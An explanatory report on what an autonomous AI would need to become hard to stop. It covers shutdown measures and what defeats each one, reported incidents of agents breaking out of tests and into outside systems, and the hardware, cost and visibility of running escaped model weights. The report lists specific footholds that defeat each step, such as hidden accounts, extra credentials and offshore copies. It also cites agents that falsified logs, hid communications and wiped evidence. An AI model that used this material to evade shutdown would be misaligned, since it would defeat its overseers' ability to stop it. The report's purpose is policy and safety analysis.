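# What an autonomous AI would need to become hard to stop

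## What would it mean for an AI to be hard to stop?

An AI system is hard to stop when the ordinary means of ending it (revoking its access, shutting down servers, blocking its payments) would leave at least one copy running. Such an AI was still hypothetical in October 2026, but the question had become practical because, during tests that year, agents from the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic got into the computers of outside companies, and American lawmakers began to call for an AI "kill switch". Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that nobody has settled who would pull such a switch, what it would shut off, or when pulling it would be justified. A company can turn off a server, but the strongest systems run across many computers at once, so "there's no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*,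 2026).

Whether unplugging many machines would stop an AI depends on what the AI controls at the time. Judging this requires some knowledge of what an AI system physically is and what it needs to function.

### What an agent runs on

A modern AI system is built around a model, which is in practice a very large file of numbers called weights. The developer produces the weights through training, a long computation on many specialised chips. The file does nothing by itself. Someone has to load it into the memory of suitable hardware and send in some text, called a prompt, from which the hardware computes a reply. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can do this, whether or not they own the model.

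Running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could have produced it, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper on whether American authorities could cut the electricity to an out-of-control AI.

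Most people use a hosted model. The provider keeps the weights on its own machines, customers send prompts over the internet, and the provider can stop answering any customer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them afterwards. I think being impossible to recall is different from being hard to stop, although people sometimes conclude from the first that open-weight models are already hard to stop.

 

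Every copy still sits on a machine whose owner can switch it off, but once the weights are published, the developer can no longer step in. Licensing can have the same effect without publication. Colgan and colleagues work through an invented case in which a developer licenses closed weights to a mid-sized firm, which adapts the model and runs it on leased capacity in a shared data centre. The developer's contract governs what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no way to turn the model off.

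A model on its own only produces text. Agent software turns that text into action by giving the model a goal, prompting it for the next step, carrying out that step with a tool such as a web browser, adding the result to the prompt, and repeating the process. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport explains why one such loop usually becomes several. The prompt grows with every step until it confuses the model or exceeds the model's length limit. The main loop therefore hands a step to a secondary loop, which starts with a clean prompt, completes the step and returns the result. A secondary loop can divide its own work in the same way.

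Anyone trying to stop an agent may have to stop dozens of loops, possibly on several machines, all calling one model. Ordinary use doesn't change the model's weights, so the agent software keeps most of what the agent needs to continue, including its goal, progress notes and any passwords, in files outside the model. Deleting the software and its files ends that agent, even though the model still answers other customers, but shutting down the model stops the agent only until the software switches to another one.

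The last ingredient is credentials: the passwords, keys and tokens that let a person or a program into an account or a system.

Suppose a dental practice has an agent that pays its suppliers. Every evening the agent finds new invoices in the practice's mailbox, compares them with the orders in the accounting package and queues payments at the bank. It depends on a hosted model in a distant data centre, an account with the model's provider, a bank card that pays for the account, and a small rented server that runs the agent software, although the dentist sees only one helper. It also needs separate credentials for the mailbox, the accounts and the bank, and a practice manager must approve anything above a thousand pounds. The provider could close the account, the server company could switch off the machine, the bank could cancel the agent's token, or the manager could change the mailbox password.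 Any of these would stop the work within minutes. If the card issuer refused payment, the work might stop at the next bill. Several of these parties could stop the agent without knowing that it was an AI.

### Footholds, and why there is no single minimum

The dentist's agent would become harder to stop each time it shed a dependency or acquired a backup for one without permission. A *foothold* is a resource that an AI controls without its overseers' permission and that helps it keep running, or recover, after a shutdown attempt. The bank token is not a foothold, because the practice granted it. A stolen list of patients is not a foothold either, unless it helps the agent stay in operation. A second server that the practice doesn't know about would qualify.

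Being hard to stop is also narrower than "loss of control", the usual phrase in policy debates. Colgan and colleagues take their definition of that phrase from the research institute RAND. It covers any situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. An AI could do terrible damage within hours and still be easy to switch off, while another could run for months on a forgotten server and do no harm beyond wasting electricity. The most important cases involve both problems, when a harmful system keeps doing harm after people have noticed it.

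There is no fixed minimum number of footholds that makes an AI hard to stop, because the number depends on who is trying to stop it. A developer can halt every process in its own data centres but can do nothing directly to a copy in someone else's. A government can reach more places, but perhaps not quickly. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the United States decided tomorrow to cut the power to an escaped AI, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do so quickly.

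Even against the same people, how hard an AI is to stop depends on how fast each side can act. The Brown paper notes in a footnote that its whole analysis assumes an agent that cannot quickly set itself up elsewhere. If the agent can move before people detect it and issue an order, turning off its hardware is unlikely to stop it. One spare server might therefore be enough to evade an authority that needs a week to act, but not a security team that needs an hour.

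How hard an AI is to stop also depends on how much harm to others officials will accept. Colgan and colleagues list cutting the power last among the possible responses because it is the least precise and does the most damage. If an AI shares a building with the computers that hold a hospital's records, the hospital's need for those records also protects the AI. The same AI on the same hardware is easy to stop if officials would accept losing the records, and hard to stop if they would not. Any claim about how little an AI would need to become hard to stop is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who is trying to stop it, by when, and how much harm they would accept.

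### Three situations

What an AI needs also depends on its starting situation. Three situations cover most cases, and this report gives each a short name.

1. *The inside agent* runs without authorisation on its developer's own systems. It depends on the developer's hardware, weights and internal credentials, and the developer can cut it off alone, provided that someone there knows it exists.
2. *The renting agent* runs its software somewhere outside and calls a hosted model over the internet. It depends on a machine for the software, an account with a provider and a way to pay, and the provider can cut it off by closing the account.
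3. *The self-hosting agent* runs its own copy of the weights on hardware outside the developer's control. It depends on that copy and on hardware powerful enough to run it, and whoever controls the hardware, its power or its network connection can cut it off.

The inside agent has the best equipment but the least independence, because a single organisation owns everything it uses. It is protected only while it goes unnoticed, and it could be discovered at any moment. The self-hosting agent is beyond the developer's reach, but it has to find and keep powerful hardware. The renting agent is less familiar but deserves as much attention, because it needs no stolen weights. Its own software is small and easy to move, while the model runs at a company that may mistake the agent for an ordinary customer.

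According to the Brown paper, some agents seem able to transfer rapidly to almost any device. This is believable for agent software, but much less so for a frontier model's weights, which most devices could not run.

Real cases may not fit neatly into one of the three categories. In Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case, the agent runs on a private copy of the weights, but its deployer put that copy there and pays for the hardware. Over several weeks the agent adds credentials under the firm's verified billing until nobody has a complete list of what it can access, which makes it hard to stop even though it never moved its weights.

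### What had happened by late 2026

News reports in 2026 used "escape" and "going rogue" for several quite different events. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Oliver Sourbut (2026) distinguishes four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. In October 2026, he wrote that the first two had happened and the other two were hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

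Breaking in is unauthorised access to somebody else's system, by technical means or by trickery. Human criminals do it every day, and Sourbut treats it as something to expect for anything connected to the internet. Breaking out means getting past the limits of the environment an AI has been placed in, typically a sealed-off test. Either can happen without the other. An opinion piece from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress, contrasts two cases. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of their test and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models broke into outside companies without having to break out first, because a vendor had left an internet connection open by mistake.

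Full escape would mean that an AI keeps running on machines outside its developer's control, where the developer can no longer stop it. A self-hosting agent is the clear case. A renting agent is borderline, because its software runs outside the developer's control but its model still runs in a provider's data centre. Neither a break-in nor a break-out is a full escape by itself, because an agent can reach another company's servers while its model still runs on machines the developer controls. The developer can then stop the agent by halting the run.

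Insider infiltration would be hidden activity by an AI within an organisation that believes it has the AI under control. The inside agent is an example. The label "hypothetical" needs the most care here because some elements of insider infiltration had already been observed. Colgan and colleagues note that agents had acquired and used credentials and accounts unknown to their operators. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, mention OpenAI agents that used an old wiki site to communicate with one another despite restrictions on doing so. Neither case is an established, lasting presence inside an organisation, but such a presence would probably involve both kinds of behaviour.

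Nobody had reported either of the two graver types, full escape and insider infiltration. Kapoor and Narayanan find some comfort in the fact that the behaviour became widely known while agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. Fortune (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found agents creating fake profiles, attacking service providers and then wiping the evidence. The institute caught them, which fits Kapoor and Narayanan's judgement. But a record of incidents contains only the ones that somebody noticed, and Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. This is a modest worry for full escape, since a large model running on someone's hardware uses power and costs money, which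 makes it harder to hide. It is a larger worry for insider infiltration, which succeeds only if nobody notices it.

### Resources and motives

Sourbut's four types describe what an AI does but not why it does it, which others debated for much of 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan write that the AI safety community largely saw the incidents as a crisis of alignment, the effort to make models pursue what their developers intend, and expected worse as agents learn to reason covertly. Security practitioners largely saw companies that had neglected basic precautions. The expert in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI* takes a view closer to the practitioners', arguing that people built a test that rewarded reaching an objective, relaxed some of the usual controls and underestimated the model, which then largely followed its instructions. "Capability is not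 the same thing as intent", the expert adds, while granting that the long chain of actions across different systems showed a capability worth taking seriously.

This report examines what resources an AI would need to be hard to stop. We can separate this question from the dispute over intent because the physical needs are much the same in each case. An agent needs hardware, electricity and working credentials whether it carries on because someone gave it a task with no end, because it in some sense aims to survive, or because a criminal launched it on purpose.

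Motive still affects the size of the risk, because it influences how likely an AI is to gather footholds and how it would use them. A careless agent might leave behind a spare account and never use it again, while one determined to keep running would have a reason to return to it. An investigator who finds the account may be unable to tell which kind of agent left it, and has to close it either way.

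## How would people stop one, and what would defeat each step?

Colgan and colleagues order six responses to an AI from the most precise to the bluntest, and set out who would have to carry out each one and why it might fail. The responses range from closing a spare account, which costs almost nothing, to cutting the power to a data centre, which can cost a great deal. The paper doesn't compare their speeds, so the speeds in the table below are rough estimates, based on how many parties would have to agree and whether anyone would need to go to court.

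| Response | Who acts | Likely speed | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the firm using the AI | Anywhere from seconds to never | Hidden activity, or nobody watching closely |
| Disconnecting the agent and revoking its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | Minutes to hours | Credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shutting down the model | Developer | Minutes to hours | Copies on machines the developer doesn't control |
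| Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | Minutes if the operator is willing, otherwise as long as a court takes | An operator who refuses, doesn't answer or has lost control of its systems |
| Forcing network companies to disconnect the facility | Internet carriers, exchanges, shared data centres | Probably days or longer | One connection that the order missed |
| Cutting grid electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | Probably days or longer | Backup power, or computers abroad |

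### Detection, credentials and the model

Every other step depends on detection, because people won't revoke the password of an agent they haven't noticed. Detection can fail because the AI hides what it is doing, and Colgan and colleagues see signs that agents in tests may already be able to do so. It can also fail because no human is looking closely, which requires no skill from the AI. In the Brown paper's hypothetical case, the agent gives falsified logs to the firm that runs it. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong while the agent spends several weeks gaining access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins collecting payments disguised as consulting fees.

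Once someone has noticed, the developer or cloud provider can disconnect the agent and cancel its credentials. This works within minutes for every credential on the company's list, but it doesn't affect accounts the agent opened for itself, and one of those may be enough to get back in. An agent that rents its servers could use a second account with a different provider in the same way. A complete list therefore matters more than the number of credentials the company cancels.

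If cancelling accounts isn't enough, the developer can stop serving the model altogether. This halts every agent that depends on the developer's machines, but it also cuts off every paying customer, so the developer has a strong reason to try narrower measures first. The shutdown fails if a copy of the weights is running on someone else's hardware, or if the agent's software can switch to another company's model.

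### Responses that depend on outsiders

If a copy is running on outside hardware, whoever runs the building would have to shut it down. Often the building is a colocation centre, whose operator rents out space, power and network connections to many customers. The operator could do this in minutes, but if it refused, getting a court to overrule it would take time.

The AI benefits from the delay an unhelpful landlord causes, but the landlord isn't a foothold because the AI doesn't control it. A second machine with a different landlord would be a foothold, and the authorities would have to start again.

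Another option is to leave the machines running and cut them off from the internet. The companies that carry traffic between networks, the exchanges where networks meet and the colocation operator would all have to cooperate, and a single overlooked connection could keep the agent online. Colgan and colleagues describe the legal powers for compelling these companies as ill-suited, untested or both. A complete disconnection would stop a renting agent if it separated the software from the model. A self-hosting agent would keep running, but it couldn't spread or reach anyone outside until somebody reconnected it.

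Having six responses offers less protection against a hostile AI than against an ordinary fault, because a hostile AI would try to make them fail together. If each of the first five had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing, all five would fail only once in 100,000 cases. But Colgan and colleagues expect officials to turn to the electricity supply when the developer is unwilling or unable to act, when the AI has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or when nobody can agree quickly enough that control has been lost. A capable AI could bring about any of these situations, partly by persuading or deceiving the people who would give the order.

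To survive every step of the ladder, an AI would need a way to stay unnoticed, an account missing from the inventory, a model the developer can't withdraw, and a machine whose owner is slow to act or beyond the reach of the courts. It would also need money to keep that machine, although the ladder doesn't include blocking payments.

Some of these resources protect an AI much more than others. Twenty spare passwords for the developer's own systems defeat only attempts to revoke its credentials, because the developer can still halt the machines. One working copy of the weights on unknown hardware in another country would defeat every step until someone found it.

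### Why cutting the power would be slow

Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately capable system that runs on identifiable hardware and whose software no developer can shut down. Their argument doesn't depend on a civilisational emergency, in which officials might simply disregard legal obstacles. Cutting the power would be most useful in the case they describe, but several obstacles stand in the way.

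Officials would first have to find the building where the agent is running. An agent on leased servers may share a building with many other firms' equipment, and the model's developer may have no record of where a customer runs it.

Data centres also keep backup batteries and generators on site so that a grid failure doesn't interrupt their customers. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Someone at the site could switch the generators off, but that person works for the operator, and people would be turning to the utility because the operator had refused to help or was absent. Cutting the grid supply may therefore achieve little unless officers enter the site or the operator helps, and with the operator's help the utility wouldn't be needed.

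The main obstacle to cutting off an AI's power is legal, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026). American electricity rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial customer when computing in one building endangers people thousands of miles away. If the companies involved won't act, Colgan and colleagues expect the realistic route to be through the courts, with the grid "at best a weak backstop". A judge might eventually grant an order, but Heatmap News points out that the agent might copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

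Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that this possibility limits their analysis. It probably rules out power cuts against most agents that rent their computers, because their software could be running somewhere else before a lawyer has finished the application. A self-hosting agent would have to find another set of powerful machines and copy a very large file onto them, so a power cut works best against a self-hosting agent with nowhere else to go. The analysis also covers only American authority, which leaves open whether a government with direct control over its utilities could act faster.

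### Options against an AI that has spread worldwide

The agent might move in time and keep moving until copies are running in many countries. For that case, RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic measures that the United States could in principle take alone and at short notice. It assumes the AI poses an imminent, catastrophic threat, so officials would accept enormous damage to stop it.

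The most violent measure is to detonate nuclear warheads in space. Each would produce an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. At a peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre conductor picks up 500 volts, which could ruin small components. A windowless building with metal siding would cut the field tenfold, and large data centres may be shielded about as well. The strongest part of the pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

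The only way to find out how much equipment the pulse would disable is to try it, and other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like a first strike. The pulse might also harm the people fighting the AI more than the AI itself, which could recover from backups while they were without electricity and communications.

People could shut down the internet to keep the copies from spreading further or coordinating, but this would also disrupt finance, public safety and much else. One way would be for the largest backbone networks to stop announcing their routes, but most of those networks are probably outside the United States. Vermeer considers the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, an easier target. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its 13 root servers have their headquarters in the United States. However, local copies of the directory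 would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

Physical disconnection looks even less practical. The world has more than 1,500 internet exchanges by one count and over 600 active or planned submarine cables, as well as satellites and private links. Any internet shutdown would also contain the AI without removing it, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

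Vermeer considers the third measure somewhat more likely to work. It involves releasing other AI programs that would either use up the computing power the rogue AI needs or find and delete its copies. Such programs are still speculative. A program built to delete copies might be too weak to succeed if it were restricted enough for people to control, although it could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to run on whatever machines it could find.

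Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that prevention and plans agreed with other countries beforehand matter more. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be impossible. Vermeer's worst case is close to the line between the two. To guard against the second kind, Gruetzemacher calls for immediate investment in limiting what an AI could attack.

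For a threat at known sites, Vermeer suggests milder measures, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres. Colgan and colleagues found that this would be too slow under existing law. The US government therefore has no fast way to stop a moderate threat like this and no good way to stop an extreme one, so it depends on private firms acting early.

### The case that early, private action is enough

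That dependence may be less alarming than it sounds. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* reports that a company can easily stop a model if it controls the servers. Vermeer, though pessimistic about global measures, told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial. You literally unplug a cable." Vermeer also thought local measures could be enough for the kinds of incident seen up to September 2026.

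A firm can unplug its own machine without legislation, a court order or help from a utility. One argument is that a competent company would therefore never let the situation in the lower half of the ladder develop, and that money for emergency powers would do more good if spent on monitoring. This argument is very strong for an inside agent and nearly as strong for a renting agent with only one provider. It is weaker once a copy is running on somebody else's hardware, and in every case it assumes that the firm notices in time and wants to act.

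Vermeer doubts that firms will want a shutdown switch, even one they could easily build, because shutting down a system has operational costs and may give competitors an advantage. Others Hall interviewed worry about the decision to shut a system down. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, notes that people might have to decide before they have all the information. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School thinks companies without the right policies in place "have no prayer".

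Automation could make some of these decisions instead of people. Axios reports that companies are experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they use. Nitzberg describes an AI kill switch as "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality", and suggests building one into data-centre chips, which would run only while they kept receiving a permission signal, perhaps every minute. The AI would then stop if nobody acted. This might even stop a stolen copy on a stranger's hardware, if that hardware had the right chips. But it would also give whoever controlled the signal a great deal of power, and a fault in the signal could halt hospitals' computers along with the agent.

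Even a willing firm has to know when to act. In another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response and no agreement on the best warning signs. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

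Their recommendations are mostly organisational. Developers should write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Governments should agree on a definition of loss of control, track computing resources and consider making firms report incidents.

### What governments have put in place

Governments have made the most progress on reporting. California, New York and the European Union now require AI incident reports, according to The Future Society, an AI policy organisation. It adds that "reporting is not response" and that no American federal plan covers what happens once a system crosses a dangerous threshold. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, which predates the RAND study, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025)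 interprets this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes caused by AI.

RAND also ran an exercise, *Infinite Potential*, in which participants played senior American security officials advising the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was behind the attack. The answer affects which of the ladder's responses are available, because officials can put pressure on a company or a foreign government, but if an agent has no owner, they can act only against the machines it runs on.

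In the United States, the most direct proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026. It was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would require companies to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The German broadcaster DW explains that the company would disable or throttle a number of technical processes rather than use a physical switch.

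The bill's trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. That would give officials the legal starting point that Somani and colleagues found missing, but people could still argue about which actions are risky.

The bill's coverage is narrow. Training the system must have cost more than $100 million in computing, and a company that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill also excludes systems that aren't offered to third parties and incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach of Hugging Face that preceded the bill began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

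The bill would therefore probably miss an inside agent running on an unreleased model. It would cover a renting agent that used a major hosted model, though the provider could already close that agent's account without an order. An order to the developer would not switch off a self-hosting agent, because the hardware belongs to someone else. The 15-day deadline might be soon enough for an agent that takes weeks to build up its access, but an agent able to move within hours could be somewhere else long before the department read the report. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals more broadly for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

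## How much computing power would it need, and could it rent a model instead?

How much computing power an AI needs outside its developer's buildings depends mostly on whether it runs its own model or rents access to one. An AI that rents can manage with a small server, but one that runs its own model needs enough specialised chips to hold all of the model's weights in memory.

### Fifty kilobytes or a terabyte

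An agent that rents its model can consist of very little data. Anyone can download OpenClaw, a free agent program that became popular in early 2026, so one OpenClaw agent differs from another only in a handful of text files describing its personality and goals. These files total about 50 kilobytes, roughly the length of a long magazine article. Keeping a history and a to-do list adds to that, but the total is probably still less than a megabyte, which a slow home connection could upload in about a second.

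A large model's weights are about a million times bigger than that megabyte. A model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), at two bytes each, fills one terabyte. The same home connection would need more than nine days to send it. Data centres have much faster lines and could send it in hours or less, but the copy can run only on a machine with enough memory, and few machines have enough.

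An agent that rents a model is small, but it depends on a provider that can close its account. A thousand copies of its text files are no safer than one if they all use the same account, and opening a separate account for each copy gives the provider a thousand chances to notice something odd.

### Where people could cut off a renting agent

Someone has to notice the agent before they can stop it, and that may be the hardest part. The agent uses few resources, and from outside it looks like any other web application that sends text to a model and acts on the reply. If it does nothing obviously illegal, people may have no reason to investigate it.

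The company that hosts the agent's software can then shut down the server. This works well with an ordinary commercial host, but badly if the software runs on a system spread across many machines with no single owner. The model provider can also close the agent's account or block requests that look like the agent's, which is enough to stop it unless it has an account with another provider. In early 2026 only the most capable models could keep an agent working for long, so few providers had to cooperate. More providers will have to cooperate as other models improve, and any company with the hardware can offer an open-weight model.

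Payment is another weak point. A card issuer can block a card quickly, but cryptocurrency is harder to stop because new tokens are easy to create. Defenders might also find flaws in the agent software and use them to disable it, although flaws in popular programs get fixed quickly. Stopping an agent could take as little as one phone call to its host. The hardest to stop would be an agent that uses an open-weight model and runs on a system without an owner.

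These agents are arguably less dangerous than escaped weights. An AI that could steal a frontier model's weights, install them elsewhere and keep them running might well be capable enough to take power from people. Copying a few text files takes much less skill, so weaker agents will probably manage it sooner, and they are likely to do the kind of harm computer viruses do, through scams, spam and stolen computing time. Viruses are still costly and hard to eradicate. Police from eight countries took down the Emotet network in 2021, and within a year it was spreading again.

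The argument is weakened by its assumption that an AI has to steal the weights it runs on. An agent can use an open-weight model without stealing it, so its obstacles would be hardware and money. An agent that rents a model also becomes more capable whenever its provider releases a better one. If renting agents started to spread, the copies best at staying online would make up a growing share of the population, even if nobody had planned it. A renting agent is still the lesser threat, because its provider can cut it off however capable it becomes.

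### What one copy of an open-weight model needs

In early December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind.

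Other measures show a longer lag. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't easily prepare a model for questions they haven't seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide to how an agent would handle unfamiliar work. A ranking based on more than 17,500 real sessions with agents gives a similar hint. K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

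An agent that switched from the best hosted model to its own copy of an open one would therefore lose two to ten months of progress. That would handicap it against defenders who have the newest models, but it wouldn't rule out anything that closed models could do a year ago.

The hardware is a bigger obstacle. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. The model uses only about 104 billion of them for each token (a word or a piece of one), because it sends each token through a few of its many specialised parts. But the next token may need different parts, so all of them have to be in memory. At two bytes each, the parameters would take up 5.6 terabytes. Compressing them to half a byte each reduces this to about 1.4 terabytes, but 问舟 considers even that practically out of reach for a single machine with consumer graphics cards.

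The file Moonshot distributes is slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes, because some of the weights keep a higher precision. The file for the previous version, K3, is the same size, and the chipmaker AMD ran K3 on one server with eight of its own accelerators. A cloud company's demonstration (2026) showed K3.1 Pro running on a server with eight Nvidia B300 graphics processors, or GPUs. Each B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them can hold the weights and leave room for the text the model is working on. The slightly older B200 has less memory, so K3 needs at least 16 of them.

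One copy needs at least eight chips. Moonshot recommends 64 or more for K3, which makes sense for a company serving many customers at once, but an agent working for itself could manage with fewer.

A server with eight B300 chips could comfortably run DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from early 2025, but would need most of a decade to repeat its training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, producing one token takes two operations for each parameter in use. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, so each token takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ operations. Training the model therefore took as much arithmetic as producing about 54 trillion tokens.

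### The monthly bill for one copy

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the price of a B300 at $10.85 an hour on 28 November 2026. This is an estimate of the market price and not a quotation from any supplier. A month has about 730 hours, so the rent for one copy of K3.1 Pro is:

8 GPUs × $10.85 × 730 hours = $63,364 a month

That is about $760,000 a year. Renting 16 B200s at $9.52 an hour would cost more, about $111,000 a month, even though the B200 is a cheaper chip. The H100, an older Nvidia chip, is cheaper still, with a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). But an H100 has only 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model's file alone would fill 20 of them. Three servers with eight H100s each would cost about $48,000 a month at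 the transaction price of $2.74 an hour, if the model ran acceptably across three machines. A reasonable range for one copy is therefore $50,000 to $110,000 a month.

Almost all of this money pays for the chips. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) calculates the cost of owning a server with eight H100s. The $350,000 purchase price, spread over two years, comes to $20 an hour, and electricity adds only $1. An AI would therefore save much more by using hardware that somebody else had paid for than by finding cheap power.

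Renting the model is far cheaper for a single agent. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens that the model reads and $10 per million that it writes, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). An agent that read ten million tokens a day and wrote one million would cost $30 a day, or about $900 a month. Its own server would cost roughly 70 times as much. On price alone, a server makes sense only for an AI that keeps about 70 such agents busy. An AI with less work than that would be paying extra only for protection against a model provider cutting it off.

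### Who would notice one copy?

The company renting out the server would be in the best position to notice the AI. It would see the name the customer gave, payments of about $2,000 a day, and a server that was never idle for long. None of this is unusual, since a small AI company might buy the same thing. The seller could probably measure how hard the chips were working, but to find out what the model was writing, it would have to inspect a customer's private work, which most sellers have good reasons not to do. Any early warning is therefore more likely to come from the account records than from inspecting the server.

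If an agent ran its own model, the network operator would see one very large download, which is routine for customers who run open-weight models, and little traffic afterwards, because a model writing 100 tokens a second produces less data than a phone call. An agent that rented a model would produce just as little traffic, but it would flow steadily to a model provider, and the operator could see the destination even if encryption hid the contents.

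One copy would use roughly 20 kilowatts of electricity, because each B300 is rated at more than a kilowatt and Epoch AI estimates that a whole facility uses about twice the rated power of its chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) equates 1.9 gigawatts with 1.5 million average American homes, so one copy uses about as much as 16 homes. That would stand out in a private house, but in a data centre with one meter for the whole building, the utility could not separate it from the other tenants' use.

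### What more computing power would buy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a nation's power will come to depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. The same reasoning applies to an AI acting for itself. More chips would let it run more copies and so do more work at once. They could also make each copy faster, up to a point.

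Fifty copies of an AI in one building can do fifty times the work, but they are no harder to switch off than one. A second copy in another building would protect the AI better, though it would mean paying rent in both places.

The most demanding use of extra chips is further training. Training needs memory for the weights and several times as much again for intermediate results, so a server that only just holds K3.1 Pro could not retrain all of it. Small adjustments to the model need much less. An AI that tried to catch up with the leading developers by training its own models would be competing with companies that use enormous numbers of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the smallest of five leading developers was using the equivalent of 615,000 H100s at the end of 2025.

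A footprint of that size would be hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how visible computing sites of different sizes are. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same amount of computation. Eight B300s are a little under 20 H100-equivalents. The last column of the table below gives the paper's findings for the three larger sizes. The figures for copies and rent are scaled up from the example above.

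| H100-equivalents | Copies of K3.1 Pro | Rent per month | Power | What would show from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | $63,000 | 20 kW | Nothing distinctive |
| 100 | 5 | $320,000 | 100 kW | Fits in a 12-metre container, with no noticeable outdoor cooling |
| 1,000 | 50 | $3.2 million | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, hard to tell from those of other buildings |
| 10,000 | 500 | $32 million | 10 MW | Large cooling plant that satellites can reliably detect |

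These findings assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. The findings also apply only to buildings that somebody has to find. If an AI rented space in a well-known data centre, the evidence would be in the seller's records, not in satellite images. A customer who spends $3 million a month will normally have a contract and regular dealings with the seller's staff, which gives people many more chances to notice that something is wrong.

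Small or scattered sites are hard to detect from their power use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that separate clusters of about 5,000 chips probably use too little electricity to be found this way. It recommends tracking the chips themselves, from the factory through any resale.

Scher and colleagues would go further and ban any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. One copy of K3.1 Pro on B300s would be just over this limit. However, a limit low enough to cover a single escaped copy is difficult to enforce, because it would also have to cover people who buy consumer gaming cards in bulk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that 100 high-end gaming cards have the same computing power as 33 H100s.

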